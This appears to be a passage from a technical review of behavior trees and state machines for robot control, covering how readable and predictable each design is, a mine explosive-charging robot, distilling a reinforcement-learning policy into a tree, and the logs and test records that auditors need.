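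It is also unclear whether behavior trees or state machines are easier to predict. *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* argues that a tree's reactiveness makes its behavior transparent and predictable. Iovino and colleagues expect operators to need more training for trees, because control can jump to a distant leaf at any tick, while the arrows in a state machine show what can follow the current state. Both views can be right because they assume different knowledge. Someone who knows whether each condition holds can work out which leaf a tree will run without knowing what happened before, but a state machine is more helpful to someone who knows only what the robot is doing now.

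Learned conditions make a behavior tree's actions harder to predict, because a person may judge a situation differently from the network. In Wake and colleagues' work, GPT-4o mistook an empty, stained cup for a full one. An observer who understood the tree and saw that the cup was empty would have predicted the wrong action.

Evidence from users is limited. *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines* (Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on how well end users understand behavior trees and state machines and use them to specify robot missions. On a five-point scale, participants rated both above the midpoint for comprehension and showed almost no preference between them. State machines scored marginally higher for overall usability. An informal research note, *CoSTAR user study* (2017), reports that people without a computer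 science background enjoyed working with trees, but it gives no figures, and their enjoyment does not show that they could predict a robot's behavior.

None of these studies seems to have tested how well people can read a tree with learned leaves. Iovino and colleagues' simulated robot used a neural network to choose its grasping points, but the network was part of a skill that both designs shared, so comparing them cannot show how the network affects readability.

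### An explosive-charging robot

*Behavior Trees in Industrial Applications* (Hallen, Iovino and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that places explosives in underground mines, where a rock face can have up to 100 drilled holes. One arm prepares a detonator and a booster charge, and a larger arm inserts them with a hose that fills the hole with explosive. The robot completed the full process in a real mine in 2023.

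The designers used a small state machine with four modes (scanning the area, detecting holes, planning and charging) and gave each mode its own tree. The robot has to resume where it left off after a power cut or emergency stop, so a single tree would have needed nodes with memory, whose logic doesn't appear in the diagram. Requests for operator input would also have made a single tree larger and harder to follow. The state machine stayed the same throughout development, while the trees changed constantly. In one change, the designers reused existing skills to make the robot wiggle the hose when it got stuck.

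Hallen and colleagues warn against making leaves too small. A separate leaf for each joint motor would be easy to reuse but would make the tree much harder to read. They also had trouble showing repetition. The charging tree handles the holes one at a time, removing each from a queue in shared memory. This worked well, but the repetition is hard to see in the tree.

The charging tree, the most complicated in the project, also has a parallel node at its root, with one branch for each arm, so the modularity theorem does not cover it. Hallen and colleagues report the designers' experience but no test with operators, and they describe no leaves trained by reinforcement learning.

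### From a readable tree to an auditable robot

The argument that a readable tree makes a robot auditable needs at least four premises:

1. The diagram matches the software that runs.
2. A person can tell from the diagram which leaf runs.
3. Each leaf does what its name suggests.
4. If every leaf does its job, the robot does too.

A behavior tree's diagram tends to match the robot's software more closely than a state machine's does. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) notes that the most common robotics library for trees runs them from text files, while most state machine frameworks define states and transitions in code. An auditor can therefore inspect the same file that the robot loads. But Köckemann, Calisi and colleagues, in *Planning for Automated Testing of Implicit Constraints in Behavior Trees*, point out that practical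 trees often contain hidden relations between nodes, such as data dependencies and ordering constraints imposed by the hardware. For example, *Place* might use a box position that *Grasp* has written to shared memory. If an engineer replaces *Grasp* with a policy that doesn't update this position, *Place* will use an old one, although the diagram looks correct. Learned leaves can also create such dependencies. Serbinowska and colleagues, for instance, allow a leaf's network to set shared variables as well as its own status.

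A log of active leaves shows which leaf ran at each tick, but not whether the conditions were right. If *Have item?* returned Success by mistake, the log looks like that of a normal trip to the goal. The engineer can address this by also recording the inputs. The warehouse robot observes 37 numbers, so at four bytes each and ten ticks a second, an eight-hour shift produces about 43 MB. Camera images of 100 kB at the same rate would take about 29 GB, which is still manageable. With the inputs, the exact network and any random numbers it used, an auditor can rerun the policy and check that it gives the recorded commands. Trace segmentation can then help locate the part of a long run that broke a requirement, although a log covers only situations that have already occurred.

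A learned leaf is named for what the designer wanted it to do, and the policy may do something else. All the leaves in the warehouse tree choose from the same 6,250 commands, so *Move to goal* can also switch off the suction. Smaller leaves are easier to test because their tasks are simpler, but they make the tree larger. Iovino and colleagues estimate about 3.5 nodes per action, so splitting four actions into twelve would increase the tree from about 14 nodes to about 42. Removing the commands a leaf doesn't need may be more useful, since an auditor can confirm the removal by reading a few lines of code.

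Tests of single leaves support the last premise only partly, because one leaf can undo another's work even if each passes its own tests. Switches between leaves also need testing, and they are easy to overlook because a tree has no arrows for them. A state machine does show them, but Iovino and colleagues note in their survey that one with n actions can have n² transitions, which makes it hard to debug and extend. The five-cube task has 22 actions, so a robot running the tree could still make up to 22 × 21 = 462 different switches from one action to another. A log of active leaves shows which switches have occurred, and an auditor can ask for tests that start just after the common or dangerous ones.

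Reading a tree can also mislead when none of its leaves is learned. Biggar and colleagues designed a decision graph for a solar-powered drone that had to photograph a target without running out of power in the air. Their first version checked the weather before the battery and looked correct. A formal check showed that in windy weather with a low battery, the drone would avoid the weather instead of landing, and could run out of power at high altitude. After they put the battery check first, the drone landed when its battery was low but never took off again. They needed another change before the design passed. A designer could easily make the same ordering mistake in a behavior tree, although this graph was not one.

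### Replacing a policy with a tree

Another reply is to distill the learned policy into a readable tree that imitates it. In *Reinforcement Learning Policy Approximation by Behavior Trees using Genetic Algorithms*, Janssen (2016) tried this with a simulated drone that collects trash in a room without hitting walls. The drone senses the eight cells around it and can move forward, turn left or turn right. Q-learning produced a table of 3,123 values for 1,041 states.

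A genetic algorithm then searched for a small tree that chose the same actions as the policy. It began with random trees, favored those that agreed with the policy most often, and combined and altered them to produce new ones. To save time, Janssen tested the trees on a Markov chain instead of in the simulator, building the chain from transitions recorded during learning. The best tree had 21 nodes, of which only 6 affected its behavior.

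| | Learned policy | Evolved tree | Tree after manual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,123 values | 6 nodes | 20 nodes |
| Same action as the policy, all states | 100% | 66% | 86% |
| Same action as the policy, steps in simulation | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| Average reward | 283 | 248 | 266 |

A person has to check 3 nodes to verify that the evolved tree avoids walls, compared with 1,448 state-action pairs in the table. But the tree is not a reliable explanation of the original policy, because it chooses a different action in about 350 of the 1,041 states. The drone rarely visits most of these states, so agreement is much higher in simulation, but rare states can be the ones that matter most for safety. If the tree replaces the policy as the drone's controller, these disagreements don't affect the audit, because the auditor is reading the controller that runs. The tree's reward is 12% lower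 than the policy's, or 6% lower after the manual changes.

Newer methods also work best on problems with a few meaningful variables, such as the tasks Scheide and colleagues describe symbolically or the pole-balancing task Schilling and colleagues solve with a decision tree. A policy that works from camera images is harder to replace with a tree, because the tree would need conditions such as "the box is upright", and a neural network would probably have to evaluate them. An auditor could then read the tree's actions but would still have to test the perception.

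### What an auditor needs beyond the diagram

| Evidence | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The exact tree file, leaf code and network weights | Whether the tested system is the one in use |
| Status tests, thresholds and error rates of learned conditions | What a reported Success actually means |
| The shared variables and commands available to each leaf | Hidden dependencies, and the worst a leaf could do |
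| Logs of statuses, inputs, commands and human interventions | What happened, and whether the policy reproduces it |
| Results for the complete tree, including the test conditions and all failures | How often the robot fails |
| The assumptions behind each proof, with evidence for them | Whether the proof applies to this robot |
| A history of changes since the tests | Which tests need repeating |

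Engineers can put some of this information into the tree. *Extending Behavior Trees for Robotic Missions with Quality Requirements* (2025) introduces a language for adding quality requirements to a tree, and participants in a preliminary evaluation said they needed such a tool. The tool does not yet check at runtime whether the robot meets the requirements. An auditor could therefore use a label such as "finishes within 30 seconds" to decide what to test, but not as evidence that the robot finishes in that time.

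The auditor also needs some control over how the evidence is collected. Suppose a robot fails in 5 of 1,000 test runs, and its operator leaves those five out of the record. The remaining 995 runs contain no failures, so an auditor who saw only those would conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3%, although the robot failed in 0.5% of the tests. To prevent this, the auditor can choose the test cases in advance and number every run, so that a missing result is noticeable.
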